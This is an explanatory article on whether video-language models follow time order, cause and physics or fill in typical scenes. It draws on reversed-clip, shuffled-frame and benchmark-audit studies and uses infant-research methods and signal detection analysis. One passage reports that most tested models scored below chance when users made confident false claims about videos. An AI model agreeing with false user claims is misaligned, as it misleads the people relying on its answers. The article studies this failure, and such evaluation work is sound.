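# Do multimodal models follow time, cause and physics in video, or fill in the usual scene?

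## The question and the logic of the tests

Video-language models take video frames and text as input and answer in text. They learn from very large collections of examples and acquire priors, which are expectations about what happens in a given kind of scene. Priors are useful because most scenes go as expected, but they also make a correct answer hard to interpret. The model may have followed the events in the clip, or it may have recognised a kitchen or a football match and reported what usually happens there. Pattern completion means reporting what usually happens in a scene instead of what the clip shows.

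In a clip of a burning candle, the candle shrinks, and "the candle is melting" is the right description. A model could produce that description by tracking the height of the wax, or by spotting a lit candle in one frame and ignoring the rest. When the clip is played backward, the candle grows. If a model still describes it as melting, its answer did not come from the movement in the video.

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents this failure in a real model. Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly identified a static property of a scene but gave the same answer about movement whether the clip ran forward or in reverse.

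Ordinary video cannot show whether a model is following events or filling in the usual scene. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* that the expected answer and the visible answer usually coincide in natural footage, so neither a right nor a wrong answer shows how the model reached it. A test has to make the expected and visible answers differ. Ordinary footage also does little to correct a model's habit of filling in the usual scene. Du and colleagues point out that training which rewards correct final answers equally rewards shortcuts, meaning any cues that yield the right answer without the ability in question.

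### How a video-language model takes in video

The model receives a limited number of still frames, not the continuous recording. Software picks them out, usually at equal intervals. Du and colleagues gave each model 32 frames per clip. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) sampled three-second clips at two or four frames a second, depending on the model, which gives about six or twelve images. That is often enough for a short clip. In a ten-minute recording, however, 32 frames are almost 19 seconds apart. If a glass falls and breaks between two of them, the frames show only the intact glass and then the broken one.

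A vision encoder then turns the frames into tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a patch of an image or of a short stretch of video. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes frame-centric encoders, which process the frames mainly one by one, from video-centric encoders, which compute across frames. If every token depends on a single frame, reversing the clip produces the same tokens in the opposite order, as *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) points out. No token then contains information about the direction of time, and the rest of the system can work it out from the tokens' positions only if it has learned to do so in training.

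The connector, or projector, then converts the tokens into a form that the language model can read and usually reduces their number. This step can remove the order of events entirely. If a connector averages the tokens of four successive moments, for example, the average is the same whichever moment came first. Han and colleagues found that connectors that keep every time step and pool only over the area of the image pass on more of the information about direction than connectors that pool over time.

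Finally, a language model processes the visual tokens together with the question and generates the answer. Its training text contains many descriptions of melting candles and hardly any of growing ones, so the prior can outweigh the visual evidence even when that evidence reaches the language model. Sethuraman and colleagues call this a prior override, and they call it an encoding failure when the signal never entered the model's representation of the video. Both produce the same wrong answer, but a change late in the model can in principle correct only a prior override, because in an encoding failure there is no signal to recover.

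### Models that generate video and models that predict features

Video generation models produce video from text, an image or earlier frames. Many are diffusion models, which learn to predict random noise that software has added to real videos. To make a new video, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step. Because these models don't answer in words, researchers either examine the videos the models produce or add noise to an existing clip and measure how badly the model predicts that noise. The error serves as a measure of surprise, meaning how improbable the clip is according to the model. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this second method to test 13 open models.

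V-JEPA, a family of encoders from the American company Meta, is trained on video without captions. Training hides regions of a video in space and time, and the model predicts abstract features of the hidden regions instead of their pixels. When the hidden part is the end of a clip, the model predicts features of future frames. Developers have to attach a language model to get answers in words. Without one, researchers can measure the prediction error or examine the features directly. Kim and colleagues call these encoders world models. In its full sense, the term means an internal representation of how the world changes that can be used to predict both events and the effects of interventions. Predicting what comes next does not by itself show that a model can predict the effects of interventions.

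### Four abilities

Discussions of video understanding often run together several abilities that a system can have separately.

Perceiving order means registering which event came earlier, and it requires no knowledge of nature. Du and colleagues build some of their tests by joining the same two segments of a cooking video in either order. Both sequences could occur, so a model can determine the order only from the frames.

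Perceiving the arrow of time means telling forward playback from backward by the one-way direction of events such as falling, breaking and mixing. Matta and colleagues give the example of a reversed video in which a large chunk of snow rises back onto a roof. A video of a door opening, however, looks like a natural video of a door closing when played backward. To tell opening from closing, a model must perceive the order of the frames, but knowledge of the arrow of time will not help it.

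Recognising a physical violation means noticing that something has happened which the laws of motion, or everyday expectations about objects, rule out. Collisions provide an exact case. Suppose that an object of mass m_A, moving at speed v_A, strikes a stationary object of mass m_B, and that no energy is lost. The struck object then leaves at

v_B = 2 m_A v_A / (m_A + m_B).

The struck object's speed, v_B, cannot exceed twice the striking object's speed, v_A, however light the struck object is. Kominsky and Carey (2024) derive this limit in *Infants' representations of michottean triggering events* and describe films that break it, in which the struck object leaves at three times the other's speed. The events in these films run forward in a normal order, but the collision alone could not have produced them. An ideal collision within the limit breaks no physical law even when it runs backward.

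Representing causes, in the strict sense, means being able to determine what an intervention would change, such as whether the second ball would have moved if someone had lifted the first one out of its path. A model may have learned that the second ball always moves after the first arrives and still be unable to determine this. Xie and colleagues state in a footnote that their benchmark covers visible cause and effect but not interventions. *FireWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark on how fires behave, treats the abilities as separate dimensions, including forecasting how smoke will spread, attributing causal mechanisms and predicting the consequences of an intervention.

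The usual kinds of test clip reach these abilities to different degrees.

| Ability | Reversed clip | Edited clip | Physically impossible clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes, if the two directions call for different answers | Yes, if the edit changes the sequence | Only incidentally |
| Arrow of time | Yes, if the process is irreversible | Only if the edit reverses something | No |
| Physical violation | Only if reversal creates one, as with rising snow | Only if the edit creates one | Yes |
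| Effects of interventions | No | Not from the clip alone | No |

The last row has no successes because a single clip shows only one course of events. To test knowledge of interventions, researchers must ask about a changed scene and have an independent way of knowing the answer, such as a simulator or a second recording.

### Reversed launching events in infant research

Several of these tests borrow from research on infants, who cannot report what they see but tend to look longer at what is new or unexpected. *Infants' understanding of the physical world* (Baillargeon) describes the violation-of-expectation method, in which infants watch a possible and an impossible event. With suitable controls, longer looking at the impossible event is evidence that they expected something else. In an experiment by Spelke and colleagues (1992), a ball rolled behind a screen, where a tall box blocked its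 path to a second box. When the screen was removed, the ball lay against either the tall box or the second box, which it could have reached only by passing through the tall one. Infants aged two and a half months looked longer at the impossible outcome.

Leslie and Keeble (1987) used reversal to study the perception of causes. They showed two groups of six-month-old infants different films, repeating each film until the infants' looking time fell to a set level, a procedure known as habituation. In the causal film, a red brick approached and touched a green brick, which moved off at once. Psychologists call this a launching event. The non-causal film showed the same movements with a half-second delay between them, so that adults no longer have the impression that one brick sets the other moving. Each group then saw its own film backward.

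Reversal changed the direction and order of movement in both films. It also exchanged the causal roles, but only in the launching film, where the green brick now launched the red one. Infants looked reliably longer when the launching film was reversed, whereas they should have found the two reversals equally new if they had registered only movement. According to the lecture notes *Detecting Launching*, a control group saw the launching film with no reversal. Kominsky and Carey cite a later study by Bélanger and Desrochers (2001) that found the same result for launching.

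The reversed launching film shows nothing impossible, since either brick can launch the other. The infants were reacting to a change from what they had just watched, so Baillargeon classes the experiment as a habituation study rather than a violation-of-expectation study. Xie and colleagues, however, present it as the model for a violation-of-expectation test of video generators. They adopt its most valuable feature, the non-causal comparison, because reversing a clip flips both the direction of time and the direction of cause and effect. Their causal example is a hammer shattering a vase, and their non-causal example is a car cruising along a highway. Everyday footage separates the two factors less cleanly than the bricks did. A shattering vase has a clearer cause than a cruising car, but it is also much harder to undo, so a model sensitive only to irreversible change might also react more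 strongly to the reversed vase clip.

The infant finding also does not show a general grasp of causes. Six-month-olds did not react when the objects exchanged roles in events where one object stayed in contact with another and carried it along. Kominsky and Carey found no such reaction at seven to eight months in "triggering" events, where contact sets off a movement that the collision cannot fully explain. *Detecting Launching* concludes that infants' ability to tell the displays apart is not yet a strong reason to say that they perceive causal interactions.

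### Chance level

The chance level of a test is the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely options and 25% with four. Many of the tests use matched pairs, which are two videos that look almost the same but require different answers to the same question. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model answers correctly on both videos, so its chance level is lower, at 25% with two options, 11.1% with three and 6.3% with four. Du and colleagues' benchmark, DyBench, mixes questions with two, three and four options, and its overall chance level is 35.1% for single videos and 13.3% for pairs.

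A model that scores at chance level may be giving the same answer every time rather than guessing at random. Matta and colleagues played every clip once forward and once backward, and Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from 2024, scored exactly 50.0%. They also report its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "forward" answers that were right) and recall (the share of forward clips that the model identified). The F1 was 66.7% for forward clips and zero for backward clips. A model that always answers "forward" would get exactly these scores, because its recall for forward clips is 1 and its precision is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667. This is an extreme forward bias, the tendency to judge a clip as playing forward whatever it shows. People have a milder form of it. In the study by Hanyu and colleagues (2023) that supplied the clips, viewers misjudged 39%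 of reversed clips and 9% of forward ones.

The same habit would score 0% on a test that contained only reversed clips. Poor perception alone cannot cause this, because a model with no preference among the answers would fall only to chance level as it perceived less of the evidence. A score clearly below chance means that something is steering the model toward the wrong option, and when a test sets the expected answer against the visible one, the prior is the obvious candidate. Small deviations from chance can be random, especially in small samples. With the 424 videos that Matta and colleagues used, random answering would typically miss 50% by two or three points, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score of 49.3% is not in itself a sign of bias.

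Sethuraman and colleagues found a larger effect when they paired videos with confident false claims about their content. Eleven of the 12 models they tested scored below the 50% chance level. In this test, the misleading cue was the user's claim. Because the claim was false by design, a model that tended to agree with it would score below chance.

Pair accuracy can reveal that a model is giving the same answer to both questions in a pair, even when its ordinary score looks unremarkable. Du and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, the DyBench questions without the video. It answered 32.8% of the single questions correctly, close to the chance level of 35.1%, but only 2.6% of the pairs, against a chance level of 13.3%. The model couldn't tell the two halves of a pair apart without the video, so it mostly gave both the same answer, which can be right for at most one of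 them.

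## Hiding or shuffling the frames of ordinary benchmarks

Most scores for video-language models come from multiple-choice questions about ordinary footage. Researchers can check what such a benchmark measures without making new videos. They ask a model the same questions several times, withhold a different part of the video each time, and see how far the score falls. If the score barely falls, the model did not need the missing information to answer most of the questions it got right.

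Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran this check on more than a hundred benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on three of them.

| Benchmark | Chance level | No video | One frame | 32 frames in order | 32 frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20 | 36 | 59 | 78 | 76 |
| Video-MME | 25 | 40 | 42 | 66 | 64 |
| TVBench | 33 | 37 | 37 | 50 | 37 |

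On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person recordings, the model scores much higher when given more than one frame, but shuffling the frames lowers its score by only two points. On TVBench, shuffling removes the model's entire gain from the video.

### What each control removes

A score above chance with no video means that the questions or answer options reveal something about the correct answer. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found such scores on all six benchmarks they tested with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. They point out that the score alone can't show whether the model is relying on its priors, met the benchmark in its training data, or benefited from badly written options. Song and colleagues give an example of badly written options from ExAct, a benchmark of expert comments on physical skills. Given only the five options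 for each item, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 picked the right one 240 times out of 300. In one item, the correct option said "participant" and the other four said "player".

A shortcut can exist without a model relying on it when the video is there. Piercy and colleagues also hid the options from Gemini 3.6 Flash, let it answer EgoSchema questions in its own words, and had a second model match each answer to the nearest option. It scored 73.9% this way, against 80.6% when it could read the options from the start, so most of its score did not depend on reading them.

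Giving the model a single frame tests whether a still image is enough. Song and colleagues trace this control to Buch and colleagues (2022), who answered many questions in earlier benchmarks from one selected frame, and to Lei and colleagues (2023), who showed that a single-frame model could beat multi-frame methods on popular datasets and called the problem single-frame bias. The result depends on which frame the model gets, since a well-chosen frame may contain the answer when the middle one does not. A low single-frame score also doesn't show that order matters, because the other frames may show an object missing from the first. That would explain why Qwen3-VL-8B improved so much on EgoSchema with 32 frames even though their order made little difference.

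Shuffling a video's frames keeps every image but removes their original order. Cores and colleagues found that models could keep their scores on existing benchmarks of temporal understanding when the frames were shuffled, and they designed the questions in their own benchmark, TVBench (2024), to depend more on time.

A lower score after shuffling does not necessarily mean that the model was using the order of events, because shuffling also breaks up continuous movement. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of very brief events, shuffling cut the accuracy of Qwen 3.6-27B on counting questions from 21.4% to 11.0%. The number of times a person claps does not depend on the order of the claps, but it is hard to tell one clap from the next when the frames are mixed up. On questions that depended on whether a brief event was visible at all, the model's accuracy barely changed, from 28.9% to 29.6%.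 A stable score does not necessarily mean that the model ignores order either, because a capable model might work out the original sequence from the shuffled frames. For example, frames of a burning candle can be put back in order by the height of the wax.

Reversing a clip keeps neighbouring frames together and changes only the direction. If a question has opposite answers in the two directions, a model that follows the frames should choose an option that is marked wrong, because the answer key is still for the forward clip. Its score should drop further than under shuffling and may fall below chance. A model that ignores order would score the same as before.

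### How far scores fall on popular benchmarks

Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, compared forward, shuffled and reversed video on eight widely used benchmarks. The accuracy of LLaVA-OV-7B, a small open model, changed little or not at all. They then replaced three of the eight with Vinoground, TempCompass and TVBench, which emphasise time, and tested LLaVA-OV-7B, LLaVA-Video-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on this second set, in per cent, with a measure of order dependence in the last column.

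| Benchmark | In order | Shuffled | Reversed | Temporal divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITATECS | 83.0 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 0.04 |
| TemporalBench (short videos) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 0.06 |
| NExT-QA | 81.5 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 0.07 |
| Perception Test | 68.8 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 0.08 |
| Video-MME (short videos) | 72.3 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 0.11 |
| Vinoground (choosing a video) | 56.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 0.21 |
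| Vinoground (choosing a caption) | 61.1 | 49.5 | 38.7 | 0.41 |
| TempCompass | 73.9 | 65.2 | 57.2 | 0.46 |
| TVBench | 54.7 | 42.3 | 33.7 | 0.55 |

On the first five benchmarks, shuffling the frames lowered the three models' scores by 0.3 to 3.3 points, and reversing them lowered scores by 1.0 to 4.4. On TempCompass and TVBench, shuffling lowered scores by 7.6 to 12.4 points and reversal by 15.3 to 21.0.

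The clearest evidence that the models use frame order comes from the Vinoground caption questions. All three models scored between 35% and 39% on reversed clips, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They often chose the caption that matched what the reversed clip showed, which a model that ignored frame order could not do. Xue and colleagues emphasise the models' insensitivity to the direction of time, and they blame both the models and the benchmarks for the small changes in scores on popular tests. But much of the blame belongs to the benchmarks, since in their own results the same three small models did respond to order when the questions required it.

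Accuracy is a coarse measure, because it changes only when the model switches to another option. Xue and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. If p_k is the probability of option k with the forward clip and r_k its probability with the reversed clip, the temporal divergence score of a question is

TDS = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / r_k).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one 90% and the other 10% on the forward clip, then 60% and 40% on the reversed clip. It chooses the same option both times, so accuracy does not change, but the score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. If reversing the clip had swapped the two probabilities, the score would be 1.76.

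The score depends on the three models that produce it, so a question that requires frame order can still score low if all three fail to use that order. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they checked 50 questions by hand, their judgement agreed with the score on 44. They used the score to select questions for AoTBench, their benchmark on the direction of time.

### How many benchmarks survive

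The audit by Song and colleagues, from October 2026, is much larger. They counted 605 video benchmarks released in five years, of which 342 had public data, and tested the 115 that had multiple-choice questions in English and did not require sound. They took at most about 300 questions from each benchmark and used models to attack them at five levels, giving the models more information at each level.

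They measure a benchmark's weakness by its exploitability, which is the best attack's accuracy minus chance accuracy. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best attack comes within five points of a reference score, normally the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames in order. If the reference model scores 70%, an attack that reaches 65% breaks the benchmark.

| Level | What the attacking models receive | Benchmarks that first break here | Counting only attacks relevant to the benchmark's claim |
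|---|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options alone | 17 | 17 |
| Text | The question and options | 13 | 6 |
| Pool | Other questions from the benchmark, with their answers | 5 | 6 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 separate frames | 27 | 33 |
| Order | Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 | 0 |
| Unbroken | | 38 | 53 |

Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 failed the check in which models saw no frames. The failure rate was 34% for benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, against 19% for older ones. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write or polish many of the questions, leave clues in the text.

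Shuffling did little damage overall. Across the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues could compare both attacks on order, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy with shuffled frames and 78% with only a tenth of the video. But many of these benchmarks were not presented as tests of order, and shuffling should not affect a question such as where the sofa stands. For the last column of the table, Song and colleagues therefore counted attacks on order only against the 18 benchmarks about time, and ignored text-only attacks on the 32 about reasoning and knowledge. Under this count, none of the 15 benchmarks that had broken at the order level still did so.

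Of the 18 benchmarks about time, ten withstood every attack and six failed the attack that used only the answer options. At least one of those six failures seems to be an artifact of the method. Gemini 3.5 Flash's reference score on TempCompass was only 42%, whereas the much smaller models tested by Xue and colleagues scored 70% or more on a selection of its tasks. An attack can come close to such a low reference score with very little success. The frame level is also weaker evidence about order than its name suggests, because the model gets the captions in sequence and can read the order from them, as with "a whole egg" followed by "a broken egg".

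The number of survivors depends on the settings. It is 45 if an attack must come within three points of the reference score, 19 if it must come within eight points, and 48 if Claude Opus 5 supplies the reference score.

Song and colleagues also screened 381,614 individual questions from 112 of the benchmarks. They dropped every question that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly from the text, the options or one frame, and every question that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B answered correctly from 32 frames, whether ordered or shuffled. This removed 76% of the distinct questions, which overstates the share with a real shortcut. Five independent random guesses at a four-option question would include at least one correct answer 76% of the time, and answering from ordered frames is not a shortcut. The remaining set is harder, but the screening also discarded many sound questions.

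After further checks, 62,142 questions remained. Song and colleagues chose 840 from the hardest of these for a new benchmark, also called Video-Index. Nine open models scored between 9% and 19% on it, and human volunteers scored 55.0%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could use software tools to pick out and inspect frames, scored 79.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.5% with similar tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 18.7% without the video, so text shortcuts explain little of its result. The comparison with people and open models is less direct, because the groups did not all answer the same questions and the screening had removed questions that two of the open Qwen models could answer.

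One of the 840 questions shows a butterfly's emergence in reverse, ending with the closed chrysalis. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 answered correctly when they had tools. All nine open models chose the usual story, in which the insect turns into a butterfly. Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake when it received a fixed set of frames.

### Reading a fall from 70% to 68%

Suppose a model answers 300 four-option questions. It gets 210 right (70%) with the frames in order and 204 right (68%) with the frames shuffled.

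The two-point gap could be due to luck, depending on which answers changed. If shuffling turned six right answers into wrong ones and changed nothing else, luck is an unlikely explanation, because six changes that were equally likely to go either way would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. If 36 right answers became wrong and 30 wrong answers became right, luck could easily produce the gap. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) therefore defines order sensitivity as the average question-by-question difference. It estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole videos, since questions about the same video are not independent. Near-duplicate questions make this problem worse, and they made up at least half the questions in 63 of the 115 benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited.

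Now suppose the two points are real. Let q be the share of questions that need order, a the model's accuracy on them with ordered frames, and g its accuracy on them with shuffled frames. If shuffling has no effect on the other questions, then

fall in score = q(a − g).

Shuffling the frames can lower the overall score by two points whether a model uses order very well or hardly at all. The drop could come from a benchmark where 3% of the questions need order and the model scores 92% on them with the frames in order and 25% with the frames shuffled. It could equally come from a benchmark where 40% of the questions need order and the model scores only five points higher on them with the frames in order.

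The model can get 68% without the original sequence, so its 70% is poor evidence that it understands time. The model may still have used the sequence when it was available, and some questions on the benchmark may need it.

*From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) reports a real case close to this one. On 200 questions from its benchmark of indoor spaces and objects, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75.5% with the frames in order and 75.0% with them fully shuffled. It scored only 68.5% with three-quarters of the order disrupted, which suggests that differences of several points are partly noise. The paper concludes that such models rely mainly on accumulated visual evidence and form a static picture of a space. GPT-5 could have answered these questions that way, since they concern the number, layout and function of things, and a static picture is all anyone would need for most of them.

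### From the questions to the model

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion. Shuffling the frames of a set of emotional video clips changed Qwen3-VL's score only from 0.551 to 0.554, which the paper calls "definitive evidence" that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. The paper's other good argument is that specialised vision models without a language component scored much lower when the same kind of clips were shuffled, so the order probably contained useful information that Qwen3-VL didn't use. But the specialised models may also have done worse simply because scrambled video was unlike anything in their training.

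The conclusion that the model treats video as an unordered bag of frames does not hold in general. In the audit by Song and colleagues, shuffling lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by only two points on Video-MME but by 14 on AoTBench, from 65% to 51%. A model that ignored frame order would have lost nothing on either. In the check on DyBench's matched pairs, a model that Du and colleagues had trained to attend to movement fell further, from 58.1% of pairs correct to 13.2%, which is chance level.

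Rankings on existing benchmarks cannot replace direct tests of how models handle frame order. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine reward models, which grade generated videos, and found no significant correlation between their success with shuffled videos and their rank on any of five published benchmarks. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.37. With only nine models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but probably not a strong one.

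Testing whether a model uses frame order requires questions whose answers depend on that order. *INFACT* (2026) takes such questions that a model has already answered correctly, shuffles or reverses the frames, and checks whether the answer changes. On the questions about factual knowledge, several open models never changed an answer and so scored 0. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.337 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 0.719. Increasing the number of frames from 8 up to 32 did not consistently improve scores. A changed answer is still weak evidence of understanding, because a model that is merely confused by scrambled frames will also change its answers.

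A stricter test uses matched pairs of videos that show the same events in both orders, and scores the model by pair accuracy. People should be able to pass the test, and the model should be able to name the separate events, so that a failure can't be explained by not recognizing them. If the model still scores at chance, it is not using the order of events in those videos. Showing that it can't use order at all would also require testing other prompts and frame rates, and checking whether its internal activations encode the order.

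## Reversed videos

In the simplest test with reversed video, researchers show a model a single clip and ask whether it runs forward or backward. A wrong answer counts against the model only if the clip contains enough evidence to determine its direction, so researchers first need to know whether people can tell.

### What people see in a reversed clip

In *Ready to detect a reversal of time's arrow*, Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa (2023) showed ten viewers 360 three-second clips from Moments in Time, a large collection of short videos sorted into 339 kinds of action. The researchers chose clips of every kind but left out videos in which the camera panned or zoomed. Each viewer saw every clip once forward and once backward, on different days, and pressed a button as soon as they had decided whether it was playing forward or backward. The viewers were wrong on 9% of forward trials and 39% of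 reversed ones.

Viewers' accuracy varied widely between clips. All ten viewers judged 66 of the clips correctly in both directions. In one of these, a boy slams a bucket into a puddle, and in reverse the splash converges on the bucket. On another 63 clips, the viewers were right half the time or less. For a clip of three cats eating from a plate, all ten viewers answered "forward" for both versions, because a cat's bobbing head looks natural either way.

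Five kinds of movement helped viewers tell forward clips from reversed ones: people, animals or vehicles moving forward; objects falling freely; particles spreading or exploding; hands dividing material; and hands adding or assembling it. Back-and-forth movement made the task harder. In a statistical model of all 360 clips, forward travel helped significantly more than free fall or spreading particles did, which makes it less clear that the task tests knowledge of physics. A person can walk backward and a car can drive in reverse without breaking any physical law, so viewers who answered "reversed" for such clips were relying on how people and cars usually move, and the correct answer depends on the same expectation.

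People preferred to answer "forward", but strong evidence quickly overcame that preference. Viewers were generally faster to answer "forward", but in the 66 clear clips they were faster to spot a reversal. Response times in those clips peaked at 1.19 seconds for "reversed" and 1.38 seconds for "forward". In a second experiment, other viewers saw 0.3-second fragments, and all of them answered "reversed" for the fragment with the converging splash.

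### AoT-PsyPhyBENCH

Matta and colleagues built their benchmark, AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, from these clips. To limit ambiguity, they removed the 148 clips with back-and-forth movement, on which viewers had averaged only 61.1%. The remaining 212 clips, each played forward and backward, make 424 videos. The benchmark uses the five helpful kinds of movement as its categories, and a clip can belong to more than one.

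| Category | What the clips show | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | People, animals or vehicles moving forward | 82 |
| Fall | Free fall and other movement under gravity | 84 |
| Diffusion | Spreading particles and explosions | 56 |
| Division | Dividing material by hand or with a tool | 37 |
| Put | Adding or assembling material by hand | 67 |

The viewers' accuracy on these 424 videos was 89.2%. This may slightly overestimate how accurate people are in general, because the same viewers' results guided the choice of clips. But the viewers were also answering as fast as they could, which may have lowered their accuracy.

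Each model received the sampled frames and an instruction to answer F or B. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.1%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9% and GPT-5 56.1%. The open models scored between 49.3% and 52.1%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on a test of this size. The best result in any setting was 61.1%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a small allowance for reasoning. Compared with people, the models did worst on forward travel and falling objects, while division was comparatively easy for both people and models.

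Matta and colleagues ran these tests in 2025, so the scores do not apply to GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. With tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered the question about the reversed butterfly clip in Video-Index. This hints at progress, but it is only one clip, and the question was not about the direction of playback.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Accuracy combines two things: how well a model can tell the directions apart, and how readily it answers "forward" when in doubt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 52.6% and called 87% of the videos forward. Let p_F be the share of forward clips that it judged correctly and p_R the share of reversed clips that it judged correctly. Half the videos ran in each direction, so

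(p_F + p_R) / 2 = 0.526

(p_F + 1 − p_R) / 2 = 0.87.

The second equation holds because the model's "forward" answers are its correct answers on forward clips plus its errors on reversed ones. Adding the two equations gives p_F + 0.5 = 1.396, so p_F is about 0.90. Subtracting the second from the first gives p_R − 0.5 = −0.344, so p_R is about 0.16. GPT-4o was right on about 90% of forward clips, close to the viewers' 91% on the full set, but on only about 16% of reversed clips, compared with the viewers' 61%.

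Signal detection theory separates the ability from the habit. Suppose that each clip gives an observer some amount of evidence for "forward", which varies from clip to clip along a bell curve. Forward clips give more evidence on average than reversed ones, and the observer answers "forward" whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. A low threshold produces a forward bias. The measure d-prime, written d′, is the distance between the averages for the two kinds of clip, in standard deviations. Moving the threshold does not change it. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the values lies, then

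d′ = z(p_F) + z(p_R)

bias = [z(p_F) − z(p_R)] / 2.

For GPT-4o, d′ = 1.26 − 1.01 = 0.25. For the viewers of all 360 clips, d′ = z(0.91) + z(0.61) = 1.34 + 0.28 = 1.62. Hanyu and colleagues give 1.7 because they used 64% correct on reversed clips instead of 61%. The comparison favors GPT-4o, because the viewers' figure includes the ambiguous clips, which the model was not tested on.

The same calculation works for the other models, using their published accuracy and F1 scores. If A is the overall accuracy and F is the F1 score for one direction, the share of videos in that direction that the model got right is (1 − A) × F / (1 − F). The results below are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

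| Observer | Accuracy (%) | Forward clips correct (%) | Reversed clips correct (%) | d′ | Bias toward "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers, benchmark clips | 89.2 | 98 | 80 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Viewers, all 360 clips | 76 | 91 | 61 | 1.62 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 56.1 | 96 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.9 | 77 | 42 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| o4-mini | 56.1 | 91 | 22 | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1 | 66 | 54 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
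| o3 | 55.2 | 92 | 18 | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 90 | 16 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 52.1 | 22 | 83 | 0.16 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3 | 86 | 12 | −0.07 | 1.1 |

The models rank differently by sensitivity (d′) than by accuracy. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy of the models in the standard setting because it was the least biased, but GPT-5 may have been better at telling the directions apart. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between their d′ values is only slightly larger than its standard error. GPT-4o's d′ has a standard error of about 0.16, so its true sensitivity could be close to zero.

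People also have a forward bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as biased as the viewers, but its d′ was only a fifth of theirs on the same clips. Removing the bias would not help the models much. Without it, GPT-4o would score about 55% and GPT-5 about 65%, compared with 92% for the viewers. These scores are calculated as the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d′/2.

A related defence is that reversed footage is rare. If one video in a thousand runs backward, a model that always answers "forward" is right 99.9% of the time, so it makes sense to learn that habit. This explains the bias well but the low d′ less easily, since people rarely see reversed footage either and still recognise it. To test whether more exposure would help, Matta and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models on up to 2,500 additional clips from Moments in Time, using each clip once forward and once reversed,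 for up to 5,000 training examples. Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B called everything forward. After 3,000 examples, it judged about 45% of the reversed clips correctly, but its score on forward clips fell from 100% to about 58%. The training had removed most of the bias but added almost no sensitivity, leaving overall accuracy at 51.4%.

### More frames, examples and reasoning

The models may have seen too few frames. At two frames a second, the rate for the Qwen models, a converging splash that lasts 0.3 seconds can fall between two frames. At four, the rate for most of the others, it appears in only one or two. People also need a high frame rate for some scenes. In an experiment described in *Recognising the dynamic form of fire*, observers judged whether two-second clips of hearth fires ran forward or backward. When the image changed only ten times a second, their accuracy fell to chance,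 and more of their wrong answers were "forward" than "backward".

Matta and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4.1 more frames. Its accuracy rose only from 57.3% at two frames a second to 60.6% at 30, which was every frame in the clip, so missing frames cannot explain its result. It could still have missed the movement if it processed the frames mainly as separate pictures, and the fire experiment suggests that people don't do the task by comparing separate pictures. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on features from a V-JEPA encoder, and it reached 88.8% accuracy with 16 frames per clip, which shows that 16 frames contain enough information for the task.

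Worked examples in the prompt mostly lowered accuracy. Matta and colleagues showed the models two or four clips with the correct answers, half forward and half backward. GPT-5 rose from 56.1% to 57.4%, while GPT-4.1 fell from 60.0% to 56.0% with two examples and 55.5% with four. GPT-4o fell to 50.7%, and with two examples it recognised only about 2% of the reversed clips.

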